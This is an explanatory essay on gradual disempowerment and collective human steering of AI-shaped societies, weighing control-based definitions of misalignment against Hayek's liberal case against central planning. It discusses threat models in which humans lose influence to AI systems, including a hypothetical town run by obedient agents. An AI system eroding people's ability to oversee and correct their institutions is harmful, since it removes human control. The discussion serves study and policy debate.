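# Collective human steering of AI-shaped societies and the liberal case against central control

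## What collective steering means and why liberals distrust it

Collective steering capacity is people's ability to notice together where their society is heading and to change its course. People use it when they vote out a government, stop shopping at a store, or stop a road from being built in their neighbourhood. The idea has become important in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, deals with one system at a time. Some researchers now hold that a society with many AI systems can be misaligned even if every system obeys its user, because people may still collectively lose the ability to change the society's direction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this worry its best-known name, which refers to the slow loss of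 human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

Critics in the classical liberal tradition, which prizes individual rights, markets and limited government, distrust the word "steering" because it implies that somebody must be in control. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) spent much of his career arguing that nobody can exercise such control competently or safely. The dispute is about whether a definition of misalignment built on human control favours a central controller, or whether a society can steer without one.

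### A town run by obedient agents

In an imaginary town of twenty thousand people, the shops, the council and the newspaper all use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own once someone instructs them. Every agent follows its instructions faithfully.

The shopkeepers instruct their agents to cut costs and raise sales. The agents take over the ordering, the bookkeeping and soon most of the serving, so the shops let staff go. Wages in the town fall and residents buy less. The agents, still raising sales as instructed, shift the trade to online customers elsewhere.

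A town treasurer instructs an AI agent to balance the budget without raising tax rates. Revenue from residents falls each year while revenue from the delivery depots on the ring road rises, so the agent recommends a permit for another depot. The councillors check the sums, find them correct and approve the permit. The town does not replace clerks who retire. The newspaper's owner wants more readers, so her agent writes each household its own edition on the subjects it likes. The paper prints nothing false, but no reporter attends council meetings any more and no two households read the same front page.

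After some years most residents dislike what the town has become. Lorries pass the school all day and half the high street stands empty. Boycotts achieve little because the shops now earn their money elsewhere, and strikes achieve even less because few residents still work in the town. Residents use agents to help write objections to the planning office, but the depot company's agents send as many letters in support, until the office can no longer read them all. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to this weakness in real institutions. Many of them rely on the time and money it takes to file hundreds of comments or applications, and AI greatly reduces both. Finally the residents elect new councillors, who learn that turning the depots away would cost a third of the budget and that nobody at the town hall can run the services without the agents.

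No agent disobeyed anyone, and nobody planned the result. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish the *direct* alignment problem, whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from the *social* alignment problem, which concerns its effects on everybody else. The town has solved all of its direct problems but none of its social ones. Großmann concludes more generally that alignment "does not compose", meaning that good behaviour in the parts does not add up to good behaviour in the whole. He cites, among others, an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. He also grants that none of the studies he reviews established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The case for the mechanism in the town therefore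 rests, for now, more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

Sceptics can rightly answer that residents did not steer freely in the past either, since supermarkets emptied high streets long before AI and councils in towns with one big employer never had much room to refuse it. The claim about AI is narrower and concerns what happens when institutions depend less on people. A mill owner had to reckon with his workers because he could not run the mill without them. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay that builds on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, describes how the economy, the state and culture drift away from human interests as they rely less on human participation. Whether this would be a new kind of loss or more of an old one remains in dispute.

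### The terms

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The town's residents lost all three parts of that loop. The newspaper no longer gave them a common picture of what was happening, the council's decisions followed the budget, and neither the boycott nor the vote changed anything. The same loop can work on a very large scale. The paper's example is the ozone layer. People detected that certain industrial chemicals were thinning it, agreed to ban them and carried out the ban, after which the layer gradually began to recover.

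A *control-based definition of misalignment* counts AI-shaped institutions as misaligned when people lose the ability to steer them, whatever the outcomes. The town would be misaligned if its residents could not have chosen otherwise, even if the depots had made it rich and pleasant. A town that ruins itself by a foolish vote is not misaligned in this sense if it can reverse the vote next year. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) comes close to this definition when it suggests that the most consequential safety failure may be the erosion of the means by which people and institutions "detect, contest, and correct error".

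Leaving outcomes out keeps the term "misaligned" useful. Großmann warns that if harm alone proves misalignment, people can relabel almost any system as misaligned once something has gone wrong, and the word becomes a general name for failure. He compares negligence law, where a court judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Residents can check their ability to change course before any harm occurs, for instance by finding out whether the town hall could still run a service by hand.

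The definition, however, leaves open which people are in control. Chin and colleagues stress that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. If the town council took over every shop's agents, the council would have more control of the town and each shopkeeper would have less. They note that a government can strengthen its control at its people's expense, but that control is not always zero-sum and everyone can lose it at once. Much of the liberal distrust starts with the worry that "the people" may in practice mean whoever acts in their name.

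Defenders of a *liberal order* mean a society of individual rights, private property, markets, competing associations and limited government under general laws. They use "liberal" in its older sense, not to refer to the left wing of American politics. Such an order deliberately keeps some decisions out of the majority's reach. Even if most citizens want a company to switch off a data centre, property law, courts and procedure will stand in their way. Any claim that AI is taking away a society's capacity for collective steering should therefore be judged against a realistic baseline, since liberal societies never fully had that capacity.

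Liberals can accept this because they think no one directs much of what works in a society. Their term for a pattern that arises from many people's actions, without anyone designing it, is *spontaneous order*. Language is a common example. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) gives two more: supply and demand set most prices without a planner, and no central agency decides what counts as "the science."

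*Centralization* is the movement of decisions from many independent holders to one or a few. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* notes that the single authority may be a majority vote as well as a ruler. The essay credits centralization with replacing a patchwork of arrangements with one framework, improving coordination, and allowing a strong response to disasters. But centralization also reduces flexibility and individual freedom. A national school curriculum, for example, ensures that every child gets an education, but its pace and method do not suit all of them.

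Liberals accept some public action, and what they accept depends on whether it is a general rule or a command. A *general rule* limits everyone's conduct but leaves them to choose their own aims. Examples are "no lorries past a school during school hours" and "whoever lets an agent sign contracts must honour what it signs". A *command* tells particular people what to do, such as ordering the bakery on Mill Street to employ four people. In practice the line can blur. If one company owns all the depots in the town, a rule about depots works very much like a command to that company.

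### The objection in four premises

The liberal objection joins old arguments against economic planning to the new definition of misalignment.

1. Steering a society needs a common aim.
2. A common aim needs a body that sets it and enforces it.
3. That body would need knowledge that it cannot have.
4. Its power would endanger freedom and pluralism, the coexistence of many ways of life and many independent associations.

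If all four premises hold, anyone who treats the loss of steering as the great danger of AI is asking, knowingly or not, for a central controller who would govern badly and threaten the liberal order. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that steering requires a central controller, while premises 3 and 4 give two independent reasons to fear one. If people can steer without a common aim, or share an aim without a central body, then liberals may be entirely right about the ignorance and danger of central power without this counting against the control-based definition. If better computers supply the knowledge a central controller lacks, the danger to freedom remains. The premises also need different kinds of evidence.

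Whether steering needs a common aim must be settled mainly by reading the definitions closely and by philosophical argument. Liberals start from the difficulty of finding such an aim. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) points out that the interests of mankind are neither well defined nor consistent, and that even nuclear deterrence, which has so far helped to prevent catastrophe, was never coordinated action towards a shared best interest. Großmann reports a similar result from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. These points show that a common aim for a whole society is hard to find, but not that steering requires one. Residents who disagree about almost everything else may agree to get rid of the lorries. Chin and colleagues speak of humanity's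 "collective capacity to set and reset goals" while holding that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. A critic may doubt that this counts as steering, and experiments cannot settle that question.

The claim that a common aim needs a central body can be tested by observation. Democracy offers it some support. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, modern democracies "periodically empower relatively few people to steer the social direction for everybody". Even the most familiar form of collective steering passes through a small group, although voters can dismiss that group and the law binds it. The rescue of the ozone layer is evidence against the claim, since it took place without a world government. Useful evidence comes from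 groups that have managed a common problem with and without a central authority, in the field and in the laboratory, and from formal models of when one decision-maker does better than many. Simulations with AI agents can easily add cases, but their results may not hold for people.

The premise about knowledge is Hayek's, and it has the longest history of debate. Hayek held that the knowledge a planner would need exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate individuals. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) divides his case into a diagnosis, that such knowledge is local and often changes too quickly for anyone to centralize it, and an institutional claim, that prices let people coordinate although nobody has an overview. The argument also extends to ordinary lawmaking. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to laws on AI, arguing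 that legislators who wanted to design a statute that maximizes general welfare would need to know the scientific facts and also everyone's circumstances and preferences. That standard is severe and may be the wrong one, because in the town, seeing that lorries pass a school all day and undoing the decision that brought them there takes far less knowledge than planning the economy.

The economist Daron Acemoglu raised the possibility in a 2023 article that Hayek was right about decentralization but that AI has changed the conditions that made him right. Testing this requires models and simulations that include the weaknesses of both markets and central planning, so that either can lose. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes both sets of weaknesses. Prices do not automatically account for rights, fair distribution, public goods or environmental damage.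 Planners face measurement errors, lost local knowledge, people who misreport to gain an advantage, bureaucratic delay, political capture and faulty models.

The relevant evidence for the danger to freedom is history, law and the present distribution of power over AI. The Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, separates this danger from the question of whether planners can know enough. Its *Are we minutes away from an AI-led Global Political Technocracy?* concedes that Hayek may no longer be right that effective central planning is impossible, but insists that it still should not be done. An agency with complete knowledge of consumers could nudge them towards whatever suited the party in power. AI researchers recognize the same danger. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts it as misalignment when AI serves society at the expense of the user, for example by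 unduly limiting personal freedom for national security. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that outcome, calls all the known remedies horrible, especially for anyone who rejects every collective method of steering on principle.

The opposing worry is that if nobody can steer, competition may lead to outcomes nobody wants. A shopkeeper who keeps her staff loses customers to a competitor who replaces his with AI, and a whole society can end up like nations in an arms race that none of them wanted and none can leave on its own.

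## What the definitions of lost control say

Whether steering a society needs a common aim, and a central body to pursue it, depends partly on what writers on AI mean by losing control. The texts that liberals distrust usually contain a definition of what people would lose, ideas for measuring the loss, and remedies. A reader can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, most people agree that poverty means going without necessities, but they disagree about whether income is the right measure of it and whether the state should relieve it with cash. Similarly, a writer on AI may define loss of control in terms any liberal could accept and then recommend requiring a government licence for every powerful model.

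### Two imagined societies

Two hypothetical societies are equally rich, and in both, AI systems perfectly obey the people who direct them. In society A, a committee of nine people directs every AI system. The systems produce nearly everything and staff the police. The other residents live comfortably on what the committee allots them but have no way to dismiss it. In society B, millions of people, firms, towns and associations each direct their own AI systems. Courts enforce contracts and a few general rules, but no person or body directs the whole society.

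A definition of lost control favours centralization if anyone who applies it has to rank A above B. A definition that ranks them equal passes this test, but it gives no reason to object when a society like B turns into one like A. The test compares the two societies as they are now. Someone who believes that competition will sooner or later take control away from everyone in B may prefer A, but that preference rests on a forecast about B, not on the meaning of control.

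The ordinary definition of alignment applies to one system at a time. Under it, neither society contains any misalignment, because every system in A does what the committee intends and every system in B does what its owner intends. The residents of A have no complaint under this definition, since none of the systems was theirs to instruct. Definitions that apply to whole societies are meant to fill this gap.

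### Getting what people want and having a say in it

Kulveit and colleagues extend the word "alignment" from machines to economies, cultures and states. In a footnote they define it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively", and add that they are not arguing about whether such systems are ethical or just. They call the end state they fear disempowerment, meaning that people have become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Only disempowerment is defined in terms of control, because a system could still give people what they want after they had lost all influence over it.

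The paper divides influence into two kinds. *Explicit* influence consists of deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or teaching children certain values. *Implicit* influence comes from institutions' reliance on human work and thought, which the paper argues keeps them from straying too far from human needs. Someone who buys a cup of coffee steers the economy a little without meaning to, and so do the farmers and baristas who supply it for the wages. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. On this account, nearly everyone steers society, in tiny amounts and mostly by accident, which is much closer to a market liberal's picture of society than to a planner's.

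Loss of control comes in degrees. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep their comforts while their share of influence shrinks. They may live on dividends or state payments while AI systems make more and more economic decisions, and they may still vote while politicians depend on AI to draft and interpret laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run activities outbid them. The paper treats even the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses.

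All but nine of A's residents fit this description of disempowerment, and B's residents do not. A critic could reply that "humans" might mean the species, in which case humans hold all the power in A and the definition does not distinguish the two societies. The wording allows that reading, and Kulveit and colleagues partly invite it when they turn from the familiar worry that a small group of people will gain power to the possibility that AI systems will. But their reasoning counts against A. They point out that even totalitarian rulers need human agents to staff their security forces, that these agents can refuse orders, and that the threat of revolt restrains governments. A committee with an obedient robot police force faces none of these limits. It also needs no taxes or labour from its subjects, so they have no implicit influence.

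The satisfaction-based definition of alignment is more of a problem. Suppose the committee in A chooses what residents read and watch, and over the years brings them to want exactly what it supplies. A now satisfies almost every want, while in B people want incompatible things and many go without. Taken literally, the footnote makes A the better aligned society. *Memetic Capture* (2026) explains why the residents might never notice. People judge culture by preferences that culture formed, so a drift caused by AI feels to them like a change in what they want, and they never feel a loss that would lead them to resist.

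Kulveit and colleagues see the difficulty but reply that even if culture largely determines what people want, one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. But this replaces what people want with what is good for them, which somebody then has to judge. *Memetic Capture* goes further and concludes that public comment, boycotts and elections are insufficient safeguards, because cultural disempowerment weakens the faculties people need to use them. If the public cannot detect the harm, someone must detect it on the public's behalf, and a committee like A's might justify itself this way. The liberal suspicion therefore fits the satisfaction-based part of the argument better than the control-based part. The satisfaction-based definition does not have to rank A higher, since a committee may be cruel or incompetent, but it gives no protection against a skilful committee.

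Society B has a weak point too, because its freedom is real only if people direct their AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in people's everyday use of language models and separates it from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two may be connected, because a team of people and AI might produce work that no longer reflects the values people would bring to it on their own, and still beat purely human teams by being more capable or efficient. More and more important work would then depart from human values, even though a person had approved each piece of it. A society can have the formal structure of B while most of its members approve whatever their agents produce.

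The same doubt applies more strongly to A. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. If so, nine overseers are in a worse position than several million.

### Measures that compare people with machines

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but admit that many of these indicators have no outside reference point. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP compared with labour's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people and the depth of people's relationships with AI. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, the role of AI in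 legal processes and security forces, and the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms.

Nearly all of these indicators compare people with machines, and very few compare people with one another. Suppose the nine-person committee in A makes all of the year's thousand major business decisions itself, so AI's share of them is zero. In B, ten thousand firms each face one major decision and six thousand leave it to their AI agents, so AI's share is 60%. By this measure, people in A have kept complete control and people in B have lost more than half of it. Yet nine people in A have decided for everybody, while in B four thousand firms have decided for themselves and the other six thousand can take the choice back next year.

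Other indicators also favour A. A committee that bans AI-made films would score perfectly on human-made culture. A would also do well on the complexity of legislation, because a one-page decree is simpler than B's mass of local bylaws and private contracts. Only one indicator on the list, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, clearly counts against A. Anyone who based policy on the others could move a society towards A while reporting that human control was growing.

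*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a single index of effective human agency, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). The paper acknowledges that the index omits how influence is distributed among people and which decisions remain open to challenge. A and B could therefore both score close to 1. The paper's definition of permanent disempowerment is more demanding. It requires that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it, however numerous and prosperous they are.

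The condition about regaining influence distinguishes the two societies if it is applied to individuals. A resident of A cannot regain influence, while a resident of B who dislikes what her bank's agent does can switch banks or sue. If the condition is applied only to humanity as a whole, the difference disappears again, because humanity never lost influence in A. Researchers could easily correct this bias without changing the definitions by adding indicators of how many people can reverse a decision that affects them and how much authority the largest single holder has. B would also score lower wherever one firm dominated a town.

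### Deciding together

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines *collective self-governance* as the capacity and the continuing act of deciding together how to govern one's community, which may be a small locality, a state or human society as a whole. The paper examines systems that work out how to reach a goal, act without a human in between and plan over long periods. People who hand important functions to such systems may lose collective self-governance in two ways. Power may diffuse away from all humans, as separate groups each delegate a little more and no single group finds the danger large enough to worry about. Or it may concentrate in what the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade call the "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms.

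Chan and colleagues also hold that self-governance requires people to understand why decisions turn out as they do. They take this from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who calls it the publicity requirement and argues that consent loses its moral force without it. A system that plans far ahead makes such understanding difficult, because an explanation of one decision may reveal little about the plan behind it.

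On this account, A is an extreme case of concentration and fails outright. B does better, since its towns and associations govern themselves even if nobody governs the whole. Of all these texts, this one counts most clearly against the committee, because its definition covers communities of every size and lists rule by a few people as a form of lost control.

The case is harder if an elected assembly replaces the committee, commands every AI system and publishes its reasons. The residents then decide together, as a whole society, how to govern themselves. Someone who applied Chan and colleagues' definition to the whole society could well rank this elected version of A above B, where nobody votes on the society's overall direction. Applying it to villages and associations would put B first, because an assembly that commands everything leaves them nothing to decide. Chan and colleagues do not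 say how to weigh the two scales. Liberals have always had more to fear from the elected version, because hardly anyone defends the committee.

Definitions that rely on fair procedure have the same gap. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) examines which humans, values and processes the word "alignment" refers to. It suggests that a system may count as aligned despite lasting disagreement if the process that sets its objectives is inclusive, transparent and fair. The committee fails this standard, but an elected assembly might meet it. The paper also casts doubt on whether any real institution can be completely legitimate, because differences in power, expertise and information always give some actors more influence. This problem is most serious in a society with only one such process, because anyone with an unfair advantage in it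 has an advantage in everything.

### Control without a seat of authority

The paper by Chin and colleagues is the most explicit attempt to define control itself. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would be met anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Buying a lottery ticket doesn't give anyone control of the draw either. They call whatever sets the goals an *entity* and whatever the entity uses to reach them a *system*. An entity in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and must be able to revise its goals. Its system needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call *requisite variety*. The aims of its parts must also agree well enough with the aims of the whole and with one another.

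An entity does not need a boss. For example, research communities spread over several continents set themselves problems and solve them without a central office approving the work. The French mathematicians who began publishing under the name Nicolas Bourbaki in the 1930s met to criticize each other's drafts, but according to Chin and colleagues, a shared ideal of mathematics held the group together.

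The paper defines a goal as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. That set can be small or large. A detailed plan for the economy aims at a very small set, while the agreement to protect the ozone layer aimed at every future in which the layer recovers, whatever else people do with their lives. On this definition, a society can steer by ruling out a few futures and leaving its members to choose among the rest. The definition therefore does not require a common aim in the strong sense that liberals reject.

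The result of comparing the two societies nonetheless depends on who counts as the entity. If the entity is the committee, A has clear goals, a system that achieves them, and parts whose aims agree because the committee commands them. No body in B has comparable control of the whole, so A does better. If the entity is each resident in turn, B does much better. Humanity is the difficult case. Chin and colleagues say it sets and resets goals although it has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Setting a goal normally means that someone chooses it, and if nobody has stated a goal, it is hard to tell whether humanity has reliably achieved it. A strict reader who required humanity's goals to be written down and its success recorded would find that B can never qualify, though the elected version of A could.

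Chin and colleagues do not read their definition so strictly, and their requirement of variety counts against that reading. They attribute humanity's resilience to its many peoples and institutions, which fail for unrelated reasons, and they count dependence on a few similar AI models as a loss of control for the species. Nine people who command everything would be an even narrower base for that resilience.

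The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that nobody can command a political system from outside. Outsiders can only disturb it, and they do best to work with its own logic. Chin and colleagues, who define control broadly, answer that it includes observing a system and shaping its conditions, which is roughly what Watson and Brezovec recommend. If so, B's courts and general rules are instruments of steering too. A liberal may fairly object that the word "control" now covers much of what liberals have always defended. It also follows that the definition favours centralization only for someone who has already decided that society must be a single entity with stated goals.

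### Where the remedies lead

The liberal objection is strongest against the remedies for lost control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner borrows two terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts *dynamism*, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with *stasis*, a regulated and engineered order that values stability and control. She says stasists want detailed rules for each new situation and someone in charge.

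Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, finds stasist habits among advocates of AI safety, though she does not think the concern itself is inherently stasist. Many long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and one perhaps safest, because a small number can coordinate more easily and are easier to oversee. Others try to restrict dangerous technology to a few actors. For some months in 2023, the standard recommendation in parts of the field was to require licences for training the most advanced models, although the paper that introduced the idea had listed it as one of several options. That August, Toner helped run workshops that concluded licensing was not feasible at the time. She most strongly criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some technologies might require worldwide surveillance. She also notes that most of the "theories of victory" she hears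 involve a single project building human-level AI and leave the question of what happens next for later.

A single licensed project under constant surveillance would go a long way towards creating society A. But none of these policies follows from the definitions of lost control, and someone who defines the loss as Chan and colleagues do has a reason to oppose them. The remedies in the texts that define lost control are more mixed, and the useful question about each is who would gain power from it.

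| Proposed remedy | Source | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, with limits on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets | Kulveit and colleagues | Lawmakers and regulators, though people keep their own aims |
| Progressive taxes on AI revenue, to support people and subsidize human work | Kulveit and colleagues | The state that collects and distributes the money |
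| AI delegates that represent individuals, with tools for forecasting, cooperation and bargaining | Kulveit and colleagues | The people and groups who use them |
| Limits on computing power, enforced by tracking its use | Chan and colleagues | Whoever does the tracking |
| Official approval of each algorithm before use, as with new drugs | Chan and colleagues | The approving agency, and firms that can afford the process |
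| Democratic control over training data | Chan and colleagues | The public or the communities concerned |
| Duties that grow with an AI company's importance, and support for new competitors | Chin and colleagues | A regulator, at the expense of the largest firms |
| Slowing down AI recommendations to a person whose ideology they are shifting significantly | Chin and colleagues | Whoever decides that someone's views have moved too far |

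Some of these proposals would spread power and others would concentrate it, and one paper may contain both kinds. Chin and colleagues borrow graduated duties from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators sorted the world's most important banks into five levels with rising capital requirements. They keep the top level empty to deter any bank from growing into it, so this central rule works against concentration. But the proposal to slow recommendations to particular people is as illiberal as most of what Toner criticizes, because an official or a company would have to monitor how individuals' beliefs change. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tracking computing power carries serious privacy risks.

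The strongest reason for central control in the work of Kulveit and colleagues is their doubt that limits on AI can last. The more wealth these limits sacrifice, the more people gain by evading them. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. The limits therefore depend on international coordination, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Countries can coordinate without a world authority, but a reader who thinks only such an authority can produce coordination will end up close to A.

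Yet the same paper contains one of the better arguments against repairing society from the centre. Suppose that in the town of obedient agents the national government taxes the depots heavily and pays every resident an income. The residents can shop on the high street again. Before, the government needed their taxes and their work, which gave them leverage over it. Now they need the government's payments, and it needs very little from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a *shifted burden*. The task of keeping the economy aligned has moved to the state, which is under its own pressure to drift away from people and has gained economic leverage over them. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture gains power over how they understand the world. Giving citizens more direct power over the state also exposes the state to whatever AI does to their culture.

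Payments fixed by a general rule would give officials less leverage than payments granted case by case, although a government that no longer depended on its people could still change the rule. The argument shows that writers who worry about lost control can start from their own premises and come to share the liberal fear of a state that holds all the resources. It does not show that leaving things alone is better, since residents without an income would still have no leverage over anyone.

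Toner concedes that a world in which AI makes the decisions and people are dead or disempowered would not count as dynamic, even if the AI economy were full of invention. Postrel does not discuss such a world, but Toner thinks it is clear from Postrel's book that she would not celebrate one in which rich corporations create and compete while most people cannot take part. Toner's concession rules out a version of B in which twenty firms direct all the AI and everyone else is left out. She also rejects A, writing of the worst AI risks that "if we handle them by massively concentrating power, we haven't succeeded".

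Postrel's five features of dynamist rules give a way to sort the remedies. Such rules

1. let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge;
2. apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways;
3. permit credible, lasting and enforceable commitments;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
5. provide a framework within which people can set up competing, more specific rules.

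Toner finds that transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, independent audits of AI companies and openly available models fit several of the five features, though she would want some friction before the most advanced models are released. The delegates and bargaining tools that Kulveit and colleagues propose seem to fit as well. Requiring an agency to approve every algorithm does not, because people with new ideas would have to justify them to a board, which is one of Postrel's complaints about stasis. Toner says she does not have the solutions. The five features protect people's freedom to act, but residents who have no work, spending or taxes to withhold would need more than that freedom to influence anything.

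## Hayek's argument that no one can direct a whole society

The claim that a central controller could never know enough comes from Hayek, who first made it in 1937 and was still defending it in the 1980s. His case against central planning contains three arguments, though people often treat it as one, and any of the three could fail while the others hold. The first is that knowledge is scattered among many people, the second is that some facts are unknown to anyone until people compete and choose, and the third is that there is no single ranking of ends for a controller to follow. Hayek aimed these arguments at planners who wanted to direct an economy in detail. Collective steering capacity requires much less than that, so each argument also has to be tested against these more modest powers.

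### Knowledge that nobody holds whole

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, began with an imaginary planner who knows what everybody wants, what resources exist and what people can make with them. For such a planner, finding the best use of the resources is a problem of pure logic, and economists had already solved it. Hayek objected that no planner is ever in that position. His argument goes roughly like this:

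1. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a surplus in somebody's warehouse.
2. These circumstances keep changing, and it is change that creates economic problems in the first place.
3. A central office cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences in place or quality may matter to the decision.
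4. The people who know the circumstances must therefore make the decisions.
5. They also need to know how their decisions fit with everybody else's, and prices can supply this.

One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Hayek granted that experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them, but they would not know which ships had room on a given day. Some of this *dispersed knowledge* is also unspoken. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he gave in German in 1968, Hayek (2002) described much of it as an ability to notice opportunities, which people could not put into words for a government agency.

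Hayek illustrated how prices work using the example of tin. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a profitable new use for it. Its price rises, so a cannery uses less of it, perhaps by switching to glass jars. That raises demand for glass, so other users of glass economize too, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for glass and then to substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly without being ordered to. Hardly any of them know why it became scarcer, and none of them need to. Hayek did not claim that the result is perfect, and he noted that prices work less well as they become more rigid.

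Hayek held that everybody plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for all or many people should each plan for themselves. He disliked the arrangement between the two, in which organized industries do the planning, and called it monopoly. His objection therefore applies to a private director as much as to a government. A company whose AI system decided what every factory should make would face the same difficulty, unless better computing can overcome it, which is a question for formal models.

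### Facts that appear only when people compete

A planner who could read every mind would still lack some facts, because nobody has them yet. In the lecture, Hayek compared competition to sporting events and poetry prizes, which would be absurd to hold if everyone knew the winners in advance. We learn which goods are scarce, how much people value them and who can make them most cheaply only as rivals try things out. The results are useful because no one could have predicted them, and they usually frustrate somebody's plans.

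In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson gives the example of deciding how much fire insurance he wanted on a house he had bought. The answer depended on how the house was built, how quickly the local fire brigade would arrive and how much risk he was willing to bear. He writes that neither he nor anyone else could have known the answer until he decided.

Better surveys or faster computers would not remove this difficulty, but the argument is hard to test. Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because an observer who already knew the facts would not need the competition. Researchers can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not. He thought the history of civilization had settled that comparison in favor of competition, but comparing whole civilizations does not show how much harm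 a particular restriction on competition would do.

*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), however, argues that competition through innovation is ambiguous because its consequences are inherently unpredictable. If nobody can foresee what rivals will discover, nobody can promise that the discoveries will serve the common good. In the town of obedient agents, competition led to cheaper ways to run a shop, but it also showed that the shops could do without the town's workers and customers.

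### A society without a ranking of ends

Hayek's remaining argument would hold even if the planner knew everything. A household or a firm is an economy in the strict sense because someone in it uses limited means to serve a single ranking of ends, as when a family puts the rent before a holiday. In Hayek's view, a market society has no such ranking, and he called it a *catallaxy* so that people would not mistake it for a large household.

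Hayek accepted that a market does not guarantee that needs most people think important are met before trivial ones, and he saw this as one of the main reasons people rebel against it. To guarantee that order, somebody would have to set a single ranking of needs that everyone must serve, and only the managers' knowledge would count. In a catallaxy, by contrast, people with opposite aims can use their own knowledge and still trade with one another.

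Hayek's argument gives the liberal objection its best support because it explains why a common aim for a whole society is dangerous as well as hard to find. But Hayek left room for one common objective, the order itself. People can want rules that improve the chances of anyone picked at random, without knowing who will benefit or agreeing on what a good life contains. On this view, steering needs a common aim only in the limited sense that people want to keep or change a rule. A control-based definition of misalignment, under which the test is whether people can still keep or change their rules, requires nothing Hayek thought impossible.

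### Made orders and grown orders

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, first published in three volumes between 1973 and 1979, distinguishes two kinds of order. A made order, or *taxis*, is one that somebody designed for a purpose, such as a company or an army. It can be only as complex as its maker can survey. A grown order, or *kosmos*, which Hayek also calls spontaneous order, arises when many individuals follow certain rules in their own circumstances. It can become far more complex than anyone could design, and it has no purpose of its own. Butler (2026), in *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty*, retells Hayek's example of a path across a field. Each walker takes the easiest route, later walkers follow the trampled grass, and eventually a path forms that nobody set out to make.

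People who rely on a grown order can influence a much larger whole than they could with a made order, but they give up control of its details. A chemist, for example, cannot build a crystal by placing each atom, but can create the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves. Companies, farms and governments are made orders within the grown order of society.

Hayek did not regard society as completely self-correcting (Barry 1982). Some rules produce no order at all: if everyone attacked every stranger on sight, nobody could cooperate. Other rules help everybody only if nearly everyone follows them, but each person would gain by ignoring them, so Hayek accepted that people may have to be made to obey them. He called the rules of law the main instrument for influencing a grown order, because people can change them deliberately, and he allowed that such an order might rest entirely on designed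 rules. According to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, he also accepted that judge-made law may come to favour a ruling elite, and that corrective legislation may then be the only practical remedy. The final volume contains a model constitution with two representative bodies, a constitutional court and emergency powers.

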